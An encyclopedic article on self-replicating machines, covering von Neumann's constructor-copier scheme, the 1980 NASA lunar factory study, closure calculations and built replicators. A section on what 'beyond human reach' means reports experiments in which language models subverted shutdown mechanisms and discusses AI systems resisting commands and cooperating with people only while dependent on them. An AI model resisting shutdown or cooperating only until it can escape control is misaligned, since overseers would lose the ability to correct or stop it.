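# Self-replicating machines and the prospect of a machine culture beyond human reach

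## What self-replicating machines are, and the claim made for them

A self-replicating machine, or replicator, builds working copies of itself, which can then do the same. It can be a single robot or a whole factory, as long as all its equipment together can reproduce itself. The idea belongs partly to mathematics and partly to engineering, where the standard example is a factory on the Moon.

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) presents a NASA team's plan for a factory on the Moon that would build copies of itself. A rocket would land about 100 tons of equipment: diggers, furnaces, machine tools, robot arms, a power plant and computers. The diggers would collect lunar soil, and the furnaces would extract metals and glass from it. The tools would shape these into parts, and the arms would join the parts into more diggers, furnaces, tools and arms until there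 was a second factory. Both factories would then repeat the process. Nobody has built this factory, or any other machine that copies itself starting from rock.

In the lunar factory, the seed is the equipment that arrives from Earth. The blueprint is the stored description of the factory. The machines follow it to build a new factory, and they also copy it so that the new factory has one too. A universal constructor is a machine that can build any machine in a given class from a description. A replicator need not be that versatile, since it only has to build copies of itself. A generation is one full cycle, from a machine to its working copy. The doubling time is how long the whole system takes to double in size or number, and it can be longer than a generation if old machines break down while new ones are still being built.

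A replicator's closure is the share of its needs for materials, parts, energy and information that it supplies itself. Vitamins are the parts it cannot make and must receive from outside. A study in *Space Solar Power Review* describes a plan in which 10 percent of each new factory's mass would come from Earth. Each 100-ton copy would need 10 tons of freight, and a thousand copies would need 10,000 tons. So a replicator with 90 percent closure can multiply only if the shipments grow at the same rate.

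### Parts, stock or raw ground

Reports of machines that "replicate" are hard to compare because the difficulty of replication depends heavily on what the machine receives ready-made. John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who founded the theory of the subject, saw that a careless choice of parts makes the problem trivial. The NASA team gave the extreme example of a robot that can reproduce very easily because it only has to insert a fuse into an otherwise finished copy of itself.

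The least demanding kind of self-replication is assembly from supplied parts. Gregory Chirikjian and his student Jackrit Suthakorn worked on this kind at Johns Hopkins University in the early 2000s. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reports that they defined self-replication as "assembling a functional robot from passive components", where the new robot is an exact copy of its builder. Von Neumann's informal picture of a physical replicator is also of this kind. His machine sits in a "sea" of spare parts, picks one out, checks it against the instructions on a tape, throws it back if it is wrong and attaches it if it is right. Freitas and Gilbreath point out that the machine is given its parts, which are already fairly complicated. A robot that replicates this way has shown that it can find, identify and join components, but it may be unable to make a motor.

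Making the parts from supplied stock is harder, because the machine has to shape plastic, metal bar or some other prepared material. RepRap, an open-source project that began in 2005, produced a 3D printer that can make a substantial fraction of its own parts, according to *Self-replicating Machines*, an overview from the engineering society IEEE. People supply the other parts. The overview describes existing machines as partial replicators, limited by their need for particular feedstock, outside energy or a person to complete each cycle.

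The NASA team's development plan shows why moving from assembly to manufacture is such a large step. As Freitas and Merkle recount it, a computer with robot arms would begin by assembling another computer and another set of arms from circuit cards and limb sections. Later it would work from individual chips, motors and gears. Eventually the arms would build the machines that make the parts, such as a gear-making machine. But a gear-making machine has parts of its own, and the system must make those too if it is to copy itself completely. It can reach closure only if the list of parts it must make eventually stops growing.

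A fully self-replicating machine would make all its parts from raw materials. The mathematician Edward F. Moore proposed such a machine in 1956 and called it an artificial living plant. It would stand on the seashore, run on sunlight, take nitrogen and oxygen from the air, magnesium and chlorine from seawater and silicon from the sand, and turn them into wires, gears, pipes and tanks for a second plant. *Self-Reproducing Machines*, the opening chapter of a book-length history of the idea, reserves that name for machines that collect and process their own raw materials, but requires them to do so only "within a defined range of environments". That qualification is fair, since neither Moore's plant nor a rabbit could reproduce on the Moon.

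*Robotic Self-Replication* (Moses and Chirikjian, 2020), a review of the field, still treats replication from raw materials as a future goal and discusses the principles needed to achieve it. The working demonstrations use supplied parts or stock, but a machine industry that survives without people has to start from raw materials.

### A short history

The idea of self-replicating machines is much older than the engineering. In 1769 the French philosopher Denis Diderot imagined a harpsichord that could feed itself and give birth to little harpsichords. *Animals and Machines*, another chapter of the same history, describes this as perhaps the first published defence of the idea, though Diderot was really writing about how animals develop.

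Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) led to a darker version of the idea. Samuel Butler argued in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a New Zealand newspaper in June 1863, that people were creating their own successors. Machines would depend on people to feed them, repair them and produce their young until they developed reproductive organs of their own, so he thought they would treat people kindly, roughly as people treat horses and dogs. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), Butler added that different machines could reproduce collectively, without any one of them doing the whole job, which is how every later factory design works. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, which traces this Victorian literature, also covers the economist Alfred Marshall and the novelist George Eliot. Around 1867, Marshall described a learning machine that makes slightly varied offspring and so undergoes natural selection.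 Eliot wrote in 1879 of machines with "conditions of self-supply, self-repair, and reproduction".

Von Neumann turned speculation into theory in lectures in the late 1940s. He described a machine that uses one blueprint twice, as instructions to follow and as data to copy. He died in 1957 with most of the work unpublished, and his colleague Arthur Burks completed it. The theory concerned logic and organisation. *From Idea to Reality* points out that it did not deal with fuel or energy, and that the machine had no way to maintain itself.

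An article in *Scientific American* in 1955 brought von Neumann's reasoning to a wide audience, and Moore proposed his seashore plant a year later. Moore was interested in the plant's potential to make money. An ordinary factory produces goods at a constant rate, but if a self-replicating plant and its descendants each copied themselves once a year, there would be more than a billion plants after 30 years (2^30 is about 1.07 billion). He knew that this growth could not continue indefinitely, and suggested designing the plants to migrate, like lemmings, to places where people could harvest them.

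NASA became interested because of the same arithmetic. In 1979 a working group of its advisers considered how to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon from a 100-ton payload. According to Freitas and Merkle, the group estimated that this would take 6,000 years with equipment that only makes solar cells, and under 20 years with equipment that also makes more equipment. Robert Frosch, who then ran the agency, said in a speech that year that the technology already existed and that development might take a decade or so. The lunar factory study came in 1980. NASA's next leadership did not fund it, and by 1983 Frosch knew of nobody working seriously on the subject.

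The prospect of software that could run such a factory has revived the idea. Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, argues that a mostly machine-run industry away from Earth becomes technically conceivable once AI can plan, operate robots and manage supply chains at least as well as human experts. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the future of AI, proposed a milestone in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) that does not involve space: a population of AI systems that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without people. She thinks this is plausible within five to ten years. Elon Musk has told investors that SpaceX will build satellite factories on the Moon with largely robotic staff. Kovac (2026), in *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*, reports the plan alongside Musk's record of missed timelines. Actual work in space is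 much less advanced. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), a speculative paper about machine industry in space, treats NASA's current efforts to use local materials as only precursors.

### The chain of conditions

The largest claim for such machines is that they could spread, last and develop a machine culture, meaning skills, designs and aims that they pass on to one another and change over time without people. They would have to meet six conditions, each of which can fail while the others hold: copy themselves, use raw material, do without parts and labour from people, grow faster than they wear out, keep their design intact and pass on what they learn.

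Copying is the condition least in doubt. Von Neumann's double use of the blueprint answers the old objection that a machine would have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain a description of the description, and so on without end. Freitas and Gilbreath also found no insoluble paradox in the concept. The supply of raw material is less certain, because a machine with a perfect blueprint still stops if the ground lacks one element it needs. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) describes a current lunar design whose designers restricted it to common rock-forming minerals wherever possible, but it still needs material from asteroids to close the cycle fully.

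Self-replicating machines can depend on humans for parts or for labour, and people tend to conflate the two. A factory could make all its components and still need a technician to clear a jammed conveyor, or robots could do all the work in a plant that imports its computer chips. Cotra's test covers both dependencies. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* she asks whether the AI systems could maintain themselves and keep growing if a plague killed everyone one day.

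A population of self-replicating machines grows only if each machine completes, on average, more than one working copy over its working life. A factory that takes three years to build a copy but breaks down permanently after two leaves no copies, however complete its closure. Repair can lengthen the factory's life, but it uses machine time and spare parts that would otherwise go into the copy.

The last two conditions are in tension. The machines have to detect and reject changes to the blueprint to keep a design intact over many generations, but they have to accept some changes to pass on what they learn. Von Neumann wanted heritable changes because he hoped machines would become more capable from one generation to the next. Most engineers who want replicators for manufacturing regard evolution as a danger, according to *Self-Reproducing Machines*, while artificial life researchers are trying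 to bring it about. The NASA team avoided the problem by leaving improvement to people, who would send new designs to the Moon by remote control. This is sensible engineering, but the factory would have no culture of its own because its improvements would come from Earth.

Someone who gave each of the six conditions an independent 80 percent chance would have to give all six together about 26 percent. But the conditions are not independent. Poor closure slows growth, and a capable AI might help with labour, repair and error-checking all at once. Machines that failed one condition could also still form an industry. If they failed only the condition about learning, the industry would grow but never change. An industry that failed only the one about human-supplied parts would depend on a supply line, so it would be much easier to stop, though it might still be valuable.

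### Three senses of "beyond human reach"

People who worry about such machines, or hope for them, often describe them as out of human hands, which can mean that the machines need nothing that people supply. Potapov expects this independence to come in stages, with early operations importing precision components, specialised tools and replacement parts, and later ones making more and more of these on site. Until the imports are no longer needed, the suppliers can halt them. Potapov therefore argues, in a way Butler would have recognised, that an AI that still needs Earth's factories has a reason to cooperate with the people who run them. That reason weakens as the AI becomes less dependent on the factories.

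Machines can also be beyond human reach because they are too far away. A radio signal takes a little over a second to reach the Moon, up to about 22 minutes to reach Mars and more than four years to reach the nearest star. An operator on Earth can slowly steer a digger on the Moon, but can't steer one on Mars from moment to moment. A von Neumann probe is a spacecraft that copies itself from local material at its destination and sends the copies onward. An order from Earth could arrive after the copies had left.

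It can also mean that the machines do not obey orders, either because they cannot or because they will not. A broken receiver or a copying error in the software that checks commands would make a machine unable to obey. Engineers have ordinary defences against both, such as spare receivers and repeated checks. But a spare receiver does not help when an AI system resists a command because obeying would interfere with its goal.

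A rover on Mars is far away, but it follows instructions and cannot make any of its own parts. The NASA team's lunar factory would have supplied nearly all its own needs but still taken its programming from Earth. Potapov cites experiments in which some leading language models in simple test environments occasionally subverted a shutdown mechanism before finishing a task. Those models still ran on computers that people own, power and repair.

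## Von Neumann's scheme for a machine that copies itself

Machine tools are generally more complicated than the things they make, as a lathe is more complicated than a bolt. In *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, which Burks edited from von Neumann's lectures and an unfinished manuscript, von Neumann (1966) explained that this is because a machine that makes another must contain a complete description of it, plus rules for doing the work. Each machine in a line of builders should therefore be simpler than the one before, until the last can build nothing. Living things contradict this, since their offspring are as complicated as they are, and some lines have become far more complicated over time.

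Von Neumann thought that both observations were right, but for machines of different sizes. Machines below some critical size can build only simpler machines, while larger ones can build machines as complicated as themselves or more so. He guessed that the critical size was in the millions of parts for machines made from one or two dozen kinds of simple part, but admitted that he had no good estimate. He also had no measure of complication, by which he meant roughly the difficulty of what a machine can do. To show that any machine could be above the threshold, he had to describe one that builds its equal.

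### One cycle of copying

The scheme has three machines and a blueprint. Write φ(X) for the blueprint of any machine X, recorded on a tape.

- The constructor, A, reads φ(X) and builds X out of parts lying around it.
- The copier, B, duplicates any blueprint it receives, whatever the blueprint describes.
- The controller, C, switches A and B on in turn, attaches a blueprint to the finished machine and cuts the two loose.

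None of the three machines can reproduce alone. A's products have no blueprint, B makes only blueprints, and C only switches, ties and cuts. Together they form a machine M = A + B + C. If M receives φ(X), it produces X with φ(X) attached. X can be any machine that A can build, so let X be M.

| Step | What exists afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | M + φ(M) |
| B turns one blueprint into three | M + φ(M) + φ(M) + φ(M) |
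| A builds a second M and uses up one blueprint | M + M + φ(M) + φ(M) |
| C attaches a blueprint to the new M and releases it | M + φ(M), and a separate M + φ(M) |

In von Neumann's lecture, B makes only two copies of the blueprint. A uses up one and the offspring takes the other, so the parent is left without a blueprint. Each cycle adds a machine, but only the newest can reproduce. Burks pointed out that a third copy solves this. In von Neumann's later design, A reads the blueprint without destroying it, so one extra copy is enough.

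Von Neumann defined A, B and C to work for any X before he chose one. He argued that he could therefore set X = M without circularity, even though C handles X and X then includes C.

### Why the blueprint has two uses

The blueprint φ(M) describes A, B and C but does not describe itself. If A followed it and nothing else happened, the new machine would have no blueprint and could not reproduce. Adding a description of the blueprint to the blueprint does not help, because the longer blueprint would need a description of the added part, and so on without end. B avoids this regress by copying the blueprint directly, which requires no description of it.

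Von Neumann's later design uses a grid of square cells. Its blueprint lists the state of every cell in the rectangle that encloses the machine, with a punctuation mark after each entry, plus a few entries for size and position. A machine that fits in a 100-by-100 rectangle has at most 10,000 cells, but its blueprint needs at least 20,012, so the machine cannot contain this description of itself. It can, however, carry the description alongside it on a tape, and a copier of fixed size can duplicate a tape of any length by working along it.

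Computer programs can use the same trick to print their own text. Such a program, called a quine, usually stores a piece of text and prints it twice, once as working code and once as the stored text. The logician Stephen Kleene proved the more general theorem that for any computable operation on program texts, there is a program that performs the operation on its own text. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, derive the possibility of self-reproducing automata directly from this theorem. That puts the logic of the scheme beyond reasonable doubt, though a quine relies on a computer to run it and a printer or screen to receive the output.

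Von Neumann had two practical reasons for making the machine copy from a description on a tape rather than inspect its own body. The parts of a machine connect in every direction, so it is hard to keep track of which ones the copier has already dealt with, whereas a tape has a beginning and an end. Inspection also means prodding each part to see how it responds, which can set off a working machine and change what the copier is trying to record. He also suspected that a general method for copying machines without a description would run into logical paradox.

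The two uses of the blueprint also determine which changes the offspring inherit. Suppose the blueprint describes an extra device D as well as M. The offspring then consists of M + D and carries φ(M + D). If an accident alters the part of the blueprint that describes D, A builds the altered device and B copies the altered text, so every later generation has the new version. A change to the description of A, B or C usually leaves the offspring sterile. Damage to the parent's body may stop it from reproducing, but it does not change the blueprint, so the offspring do not inherit it. Von Neumann used heritable change to distinguish real self-reproduction from the growth of crystals, which also make more of themselves.

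Von Neumann proposed the scheme in 1948, five years before the discovery of DNA's structure. Freitas and Merkle set out the parallels that observers later found in living cells. Ribosomes, which build proteins from genetic instructions, correspond to the constructor (A). The enzymes that duplicate DNA correspond to the copier (B), and the molecules that switch genes on and off correspond to the controller (C). DNA itself corresponds to the blueprint. The match is incomplete, but cells do both follow the instructions in DNA and copy it.

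### From floating parts to a grid of cells

Von Neumann's first version of the scheme, the kinematic model, places a machine in a sea of spare parts. Burks pieced together a list of eight kinds of part from listeners' notes and memories of von Neumann's lectures in June 1948. Four of them produce, pass on or combine signals. The others are a rigid girder, a muscle that contracts to zero length when it receives a signal, a welder and a cutter. To join two girders, one muscle would pull them together while another pulled the welder into place. The machine would identify parts by testing them with two feelers. For example, a girder would carry no signal, while a muscle would contract.

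The tape is a zigzag chain of girders. An extra girder at a corner stands for 1, and a bare corner stands for 0. The machine can therefore make a new tape from the same parts it uses to build everything else. Alan Turing's theoretical computer, which inspired the scheme, keeps its tape separate from the head that reads it. Gershenfeld, in *Self-Reproducing Ideas*, calls that separation unphysical.

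The lake, though easy to imagine, was hard to turn into a proof. Burks (1969), in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata*, asks how the machine would find the parts and places that its muscles, cutters and welders must work on. Exact rules for this would be complicated, and he doubted they were worth the trouble. The floating parts are too unlike real ones to teach much about mechanics or chemistry, and their movements get in the way of the logic. Von Neumann also wanted to leave geometry, forces and chemistry for later. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested a grid of cells. According to Freitas and Merkle, von Neumann first considered a three-dimensional grid and bought the largest box of Tinker Toys he could find to work it out, but colleagues then showed him that two dimensions were enough.

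In this cellular model, an endless sheet of square cells changes in steps. Every cell is in one of 29 states, and its next state depends only on its present state and those of its four neighbours. One state is blank. Eight "ordinary transmission" states carry signals; there are eight because a cell can point in any of four directions and be either active or at rest. Eight "special transmission" states also carry signals, but they mainly turn blank cells into working ones and back again. Four "confluent" states combine, delay and split signals. The remaining eight are brief stages that a blank cell passes through as it becomes something else.

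To build its offspring, the parent extends an arm, a path of transmission cells, into blank territory. The tip of the arm sets one cell at a time to the state specified by the blueprint. The arm can leave behind only cells at rest, so the new machine is dormant at first. The parent then copies the blueprint onto the new machine's tape, sends in a pulse to start it and withdraws the arm. The offspring consists of cells that were already there and have changed state, so no material has moved.

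Von Neumann worked on this design for about a year from the autumn of 1952 and stopped with the tape unit almost finished. Burks corrected the errors, finished the unit and showed how to complete the constructor, and the book came out in 1966. One error he found was that when the machine was reading around square 200 of its tape, a signal to start a component could collide with a signal to stop it. The easier fix was to leave the first 250 squares unused. The other was to add a small pattern of cells that lets two signals cross without mixing.

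The second repair would have left the machine with a part it could not build, because the crossing pattern contains cells that are active from the start and the arm can build only cells at rest. Burks solved this by having the parent build the pattern in dormant form and adding devices that switch it on after the offspring starts up. A designer therefore has to plan for closure even on a grid, where material is freely available. Freitas and Merkle cite a general warning from the researcher Barry McMullin that a so-called universal constructor is not automatically one of the machines it can construct.

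The proof was on paper, and for decades no computer could run the design. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a 1955 estimate put one machine and its tape at about 200,000 cells, and the first implementation, somewhat simplified, appeared in 1995. The estimate is well below von Neumann's guess of millions of parts, although a cell is not quite the kind of part he had in mind. Much smaller patterns can copy themselves if they do not also need to be able to build everything else. The computer scientist Christopher Langton published the best-known ones, his self-replicating loops, in 1984.

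### Copying oneself or being copied

A photocopier copies a page without the page doing anything. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about a computer file, which needs an operating system to carry out the copy command. The problem is more awkward on a grid, because the rule that updates the cells can do the copying. Nils Barricelli ran the first computer experiments of this kind at Princeton in 1953, following hand-drawn trials in which his rule made a number n in a row of squares reappear n places away at the next step.

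In *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata*, Doubrovinski (2026) tries to distinguish the two exactly. One of his test cases is a rule that sets each cell to 1 if the sum of its four neighbours is odd and to 0 if it is even. After certain numbers of steps, any starting pattern appears in 4 copies, then 16, then 64 and so on. The rule produces these copies regardless of what the pattern is, but a count of offspring would still rank the pattern alongside von Neumann's machine.

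His definition has four conditions. The number of copies must grow without limit. The object must divide into a code, where most changes show up in the offspring, and a machine, where most do not. The code must allow someone to work out the machine with little extra information. The code must also stop multiplying if someone removes the machine. The odd-or-even rule fails this last condition because it keeps copying whatever remains.

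The second condition requires someone to tamper with the object, and Doubrovinski shows why observation alone is not enough by comparing two worlds. In one, each offspring's machine is built from the parent's tape, and in the other it is copied directly from the parent's machine. As long as the parent is sound, the two family trees are identical, so no measurement of them can tell the worlds apart. But if someone damages the parent's machine, the offspring are sound in the first world and damaged in the second.

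He also proposes a measure of how much the object contributes to its own copying. It is the complexity, given the rules of the object's world, of the simplest machinery that could replace the object's own and still keep producing copies. If a single cell next to the code would be enough, the measure is close to zero, however elaborate the object looks. The NASA team's fuse-inserting robot is a physical example of this.

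This distinction seems right, but the paper is a preprint, and its definition covers only cellular automata. Doubrovinski proves that the definition excludes the trivial cases, but his claim that it includes von Neumann's machine rests on hypotheses he states but does not prove. Some physicists use a looser definition, in which a system reproduces if its copies multiply exponentially when building blocks are plentiful. That definition suits laboratory work, where the experimenter always supplies the blocks.

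### What people have built

Physical replicators have mostly been very simple. The British geneticist Lionel Penrose complained that the body of von Neumann's floating machine would need at least 32,000 parts and its tape 150,000 bits of information. In the 1950s he made replicators out of plywood instead. He cut blocks with hooks and sloping edges, which had no blueprint apart from their own shape, and shook them in a tray. Two blocks could hook together in either of two arrangements. Loose blocks did not catch on each other, but a pair that Penrose had already hooked together tilted its neighbours so that they joined in the same arrangement.

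Victor Zykov, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Cornell built a robot that could assemble a copy of itself, and described it in *Nature* in 2005. It was a stack of four cubes, each about 10 centimetres across and containing a motor, electromagnets and a computer with the whole program. People supplied the power and placed new cubes at fixed feeding points. The robot bent over, picked up the cubes and stacked them into a second robot in a few minutes. This is the assembly step of von Neumann's scheme, although each cube was already most of a robot.

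In the same year, Saul Griffith and colleagues at MIT built a system closer to von Neumann's lake of parts. Electronic tiles drifted at random on an air table and latched together when they met. A string of five tiles in two colours collected matching tiles and released wrong ones until a second string had formed in the same order. The team supplied the tiles, with their electronics and program, and the air that moved them. In von Neumann's terms, the system acted as the copier B but had no constructor A, because the string did not describe anything else.

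Unlike the cubes and tiles, RepRap's 3D printer can make parts but cannot assemble them. A person has to put the new printer together and supply its motors, electronics and metal rods, as well as the plastic and the design files. In 2022, Amira Abdel-Rahman and colleagues, including Gershenfeld, proposed swarms of robots that would build structures and more robots from a common set of prefabricated blocks. Doubrovinski mentions current attempts to make physical replicators from DNA origami, which is DNA folded into designed shapes. Their building blocks also come from outside.

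Freitas and Merkle observed in 2004 that small devices that assemble themselves from a few simpler parts were remarkably easy to build, while working replicators on von Neumann's plan were scarce. In 1998, a conference had offered 1,000 dollars for a live demonstration of a self-replicating machine in any physical medium, and received no entries. The devices built since then would have had a good claim to the prize. But each does only one or two of the jobs in von Neumann's scheme, and people or prefabricated parts do the rest. None reads a separate blueprint, builds a complete machine from it and gives the new machine a copy of the blueprint.

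### Parts and energy taken as given

Von Neumann looked for parts "neither too large nor too small" and thought 10 to 15 kinds would be enough. He said that by assuming these parts he had "thrown half of the problem out the window", perhaps the more important half. The proof does not explain how to make a muscle or a signalling element, and it assumes that the supply of parts never runs out.

Von Neumann also left out energy, though he thought of adding a battery to the kinematic model later, as one more part for the machine to find in the lake. On the grid, cells change state without using energy and never wear out.

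He and Burks therefore proved only that if a world supplies suitable parts and energy without limit, some arrangement of those parts can turn them into copies of itself. The same scheme would work for a machine that starts from ore, but the constructor A would have to include the furnaces, the chemical plant, the tools for making every part and the power supply, and φ(M) would have to describe them all. The proof gives no reason to think that anyone can build such an A from the materials in a given piece of ground.

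## A factory that builds itself from lunar rock

In the summer of 1980, four members of a NASA study group tried to work out what von Neumann's constructor would have to contain if lunar soil were its only raw material. According to Freitas and Merkle, the leaders of the ten-week study had informally decided to avoid the controversial subject of full self-replication. Frosch, then head of NASA, visited in the third week and insisted that someone look at it. Rodger Cliff, Robert Freitas, Richard Laing and Georg von Tiesenhausen left a team studying ordinary space manufacturing and formed their own.

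They worked on two designs. Von Tiesenhausen's is a factory of fixed size that builds complete, separate copies of itself and might need gigawatts of power. Freitas's starts as a 100-ton seed and grows outward at its edge. It has made a second factory once it has added another 100 tons of equipment in the right proportions. The figures below are for Freitas's design.

### From soil to new machines

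After landing, the seed would unfold into a disc 120 metres across. Five paving robots would use focused sunlight to melt levelled soil into a floor of basalt slabs. A roof of solar cells would stand three or four metres above the floor, and the main computer would sit at the centre, partly underground for some protection from radiation. Setup would take one working year. Freitas and Gilbreath count each working year as two calendar years because the factory runs on sunlight and the lunar night lasts two weeks.

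Mining robots, modified front loaders, would dig a ring-shaped pit around the disc and carry the soil to hoppers at the disc's edge. They would later dump the waste along the inner side of the pit, so that the paving robots could cover it and the factory could expand.

*Appendix 5E* of the study describes how the plant then processes the soil chemically. Magnets pull out the free iron, which makes up about 0.5 percent of the soil. To separate the minerals, the plant suspends powdered soil in a liquid and adjusts the acidity until one mineral has no electric charge. A voltage then draws the others away. Hydrofluoric acid converts the silicon and metal oxides in the soil to fluorine compounds. The silicon compound boils off as a gas, and further steps separate the salts of calcium, aluminium, iron, magnesium and titanium. Sodium metal then strips the fluorine from these salts to leave pure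 metal, and the plant recovers the sodium.

The plant gets its scarcer elements in other ways. Heating the soil to about 1,000°C releases trapped gases that contain hydrogen, carbon and nitrogen. Phosphorus, fluorine and chlorine come mainly from apatite, a mineral that is rare on the Moon. Hydrofluoric acid eats through ordinary pipes and tanks, so the team suggested using special steels or a lining of wax or plastic.

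The metal then goes to the workshop, which *Appendix 5F* describes. The team thought that four processes could make nearly all the mechanical parts: casting in plaster, depositing metal vapour, drawing fibres and cutting with a laser. A casting robot presses a pattern into wet plaster, or carves the shape itself if it has no pattern, and molten aluminium fills the mould. The robot then breaks the mould and reuses the plaster. Aluminium vapour settles into thin sheets for solar cells and mirrors, and the laser slices some of the sheets into wire. Spun basalt threads insulate the wire. The team estimated that about one part in ten would need more accuracy than casting can give, and the laser finishes these parts.

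Finished parts go to a warehouse. Assembly robots join them into larger units, other robots inspect the units, and mobile robots carry them to the rim and install them. The chemical plant, the workshop and the assembly area have to grow at the same rate, or the slowest will hold up the other two. The factory could also pack a complete new seed and send it to another site.

### Assumed and calculated figures

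Three of the study's most quoted numbers are assumptions. The first is the seed's mass of 100 tons. The team chose this figure because it was roughly what four Apollo missions could land, it lay between earlier estimates for other projects, and some equipment cannot shrink much further. For example, the smallest workable acid plant weighs about a ton, and the design has two of 1.25 tons each. The second assumption is that the seed makes its own weight in equipment in one working year, and the third is that it processes 40 kilograms of soil for every kilogram of equipment.

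On these assumptions, the factory needs 4,000 tons of soil a year. The casting robot's workload depends on one more guess, that the average part weighs 100 grams. The average is about 500 grams in a car and a kilogram in an aircraft, so the team considered this cautious. A 100-ton factory then has a million parts, and the robot must make one about every 30 seconds all year.

The team found the mass and power of the equipment by scaling earlier designs for chemical plants and workshops to the required flow.

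| Equipment | Mass, tons | Power, megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical plant | 15.3 to 76.4 | 0.38 to 11 |
| Workshop, without chip-making | 0.14 to 20.4 | up to 0.35 |
| Solar roof | 22 | supplies the rest |
| Paving and mining robots | 16.4 | up to 0.02 |
| Assembly, storage, transport and repair | 6.1 to 7.2 | 0.06 to 0.08 |
| Computer and navigation beacons | 3.2 | 0.04 |
| Total | 63 to 146 | 0.47 to 11.5 |

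The estimated range of 63 to 146 tons includes the assumed 100, so equipment that can produce 100 tons a year might itself weigh 100 tons. This is the main evidence that the design is consistent. But a 146-ton seed would need almost a year and a half of working time to make its own weight. The totals also exclude the equipment for making computer chips, which weighs 3 tons in the study's main table and 7 tons in *Appendix 5F*. Freitas and Gilbreath call the figures crude estimates and the design a proof of principle.

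### Having an element, having enough of it and having it in time

The team asked whether the factory could make everything it needs, make enough of it, and make it fast enough. They called these qualitative, quantitative and throughput closure.

The factory needs a little boron, for example, to make working silicon chips. Lunar soil contains boron, but *Appendix 5E* assumes only about one part per million, so 4,000 tons of soil yield at most 4 kilograms. The team thought that was enough for at least a ton of chips, but the factory must process all 4,000 tons within a year to get the boron in time. A design that used all 84 elements common in industry could in principle find every one of them on the Moon, but it would have to process so much soil that each copy would take between 100 and 1,000 years.

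Freitas and Zachary (1981) turned this into a calculation. For each element n, let Oₙ be its share of the factory's mass, Iₙ its share of the soil and Eₙ the fraction that the plant manages to extract. To make one kilogram of factory, the plant must process this many kilograms of soil to get enough of that element:

Rₙ = Oₙ / (Eₙ × Iₙ)

The factory can extract every element in turn from the same soil, so the amount of soil it needs for full closure is the highest Rₙ. If it processes a smaller amount, R, it gets all it needs of each element whose Rₙ is no more than R, and a fraction R/Rₙ of what it needs of each of the others. The total mass of these amounts, divided by the mass of the factory, is the closure of the whole factory.

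They assumed that the plant extracts 93 percent of every element, and tried three guesses at what a factory consists of.

| Assumed composition | Elements | Soil per kilogram of factory for full closure |
|---|---|---|
| The lunar factory's own list | 18 | 45 kg |
| Average American use of non-fuel materials | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| American industry in more detail | 84 | 2,984 kg |

All three pass 90 percent closure with only 2 to 14 kilograms of soil, so nearly all the digging is for the last tenth. Freitas and Zachary sensibly concluded that a designer should either import the last 5 to 10 percent or avoid rare elements from the start. The lunar factory avoids rare elements but still needs 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram, slightly more than the 40 the team assumed elsewhere.

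Measuring closure by mass can be misleading, because a factory may stop for lack of something that weighs almost nothing. Suppose chlorine makes up 0.1 percent of a factory's mass. At the 25.6 parts per million in the study's soil table, the plant must process about 42 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory to get enough. If it processes only 14, it gets a third of the chlorine it needs, but its closure falls by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A factory that is 99.9 percent closed might therefore be unable to copy itself. The study also uses a simpler measure, the Tukey ratio, which is the mass of supplies from outside divided by the mass of everything that goes into a copy. The ratio is zero for a factory that needs no outside supplies, but above zero it can mislead in the same way.

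Whether the factory can make all its own parts depends on how fast the list of parts grows. Suppose that each part on the list adds, on average, r new ones. If r is 1 or more, the list never ends. If r stays at 0.5, the list ends at twice its original length, and if it stays at 0.9, at ten times. The list must end, as von Tiesenhausen argued, because all existing machines together contain a finite number of kinds of part, and the industry of the whole Earth does make all its own machines. But a finite list can still be far too long for a 100-ton factory, and Freitas and Zachary admit that nobody knows the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy.

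### Energy and information

The factory also needs a power source that it can copy, so von Tiesenhausen chose solar cells over a nuclear plant. About 15 megawatts of sunlight fall on a disc 120 metres across when the Sun is overhead. To meet the team's nominal requirement of 1.7 megawatts, the cells would have to convert about 11 percent of that light, which ordinary cells can easily do. To meet the top estimate of 11.5 megawatts, they would have to convert 75 percent, far more than any existing solar cell can. The team expected the lower figures to be nearer the truth because its chemistry works in liquids and avoids the furnaces that use the most power. If the higher figures are right, the roof would have to be much larger than the floor, and the factory would have to make the extra cells for every copy.

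The team estimated that the computers would need about 16 billion bits (2 gigabytes) to run the factory and 272 billion bits (34 gigabytes) to describe it. A present-day phone can hold both. Much of the description maps the surfaces of a million parts, at about 100,000 bits per part.

Storing the description is easier than using it to control the factory's machines, and some control tasks are much harder than others. *Appendix 5E* counts 34 units and 111 pipe junctions in the acid plant, and a simple program could open and close the valves. But the team left burst pipes, jammed fixtures and explosions to mobile robots, which would have to find and repair the damage. The study includes a memory allowance for these robots but no program that could do their job. It also allows for people on Earth to direct the work, in which case the factory could still copy its equipment but would not have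 closure of information.

### What a proof would take

*Appendix 5E* makes a good case that the factory could obtain every element it needs. The team began with a short list of materials for structures, electronics and magnets, and added the chemicals required to produce them. It then checked whether the plant could make those chemicals from materials already on the list, and repeated this until there was nothing new to add. The final list has 18 elements, 12 minerals or types of mineral and 11 other chemicals. Boron is the least certain item, because nobody had yet identified a boron mineral on the Moon and the team could not specify how to extract it.

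The lunar rock has plenty of aluminium, iron, silicon and oxygen, but hydrogen could run short. The factory needs hydrogen for water, ammonia and several acids. The team expected to extract 200 kilograms a year and assigned all of it: 39 percent to water, 27 percent to ammonia, 29 percent to other chemicals and 5 percent to leaks and other losses.

This budget assumes that the plant extracts all the hydrogen in the soil. At the 93 percent extraction rate that the team used elsewhere, the plant would get 186 kilograms, less than the 190 it needs before any losses. The study's other soil table lists slightly more hydrogen, and with that figure the plant would get 204 kilograms, so whether it gets enough depends on rounding. The team saw that the margin was small and suggested remedies such as finding richer soil, accepting slower copying or importing a little hydrogen from Earth.

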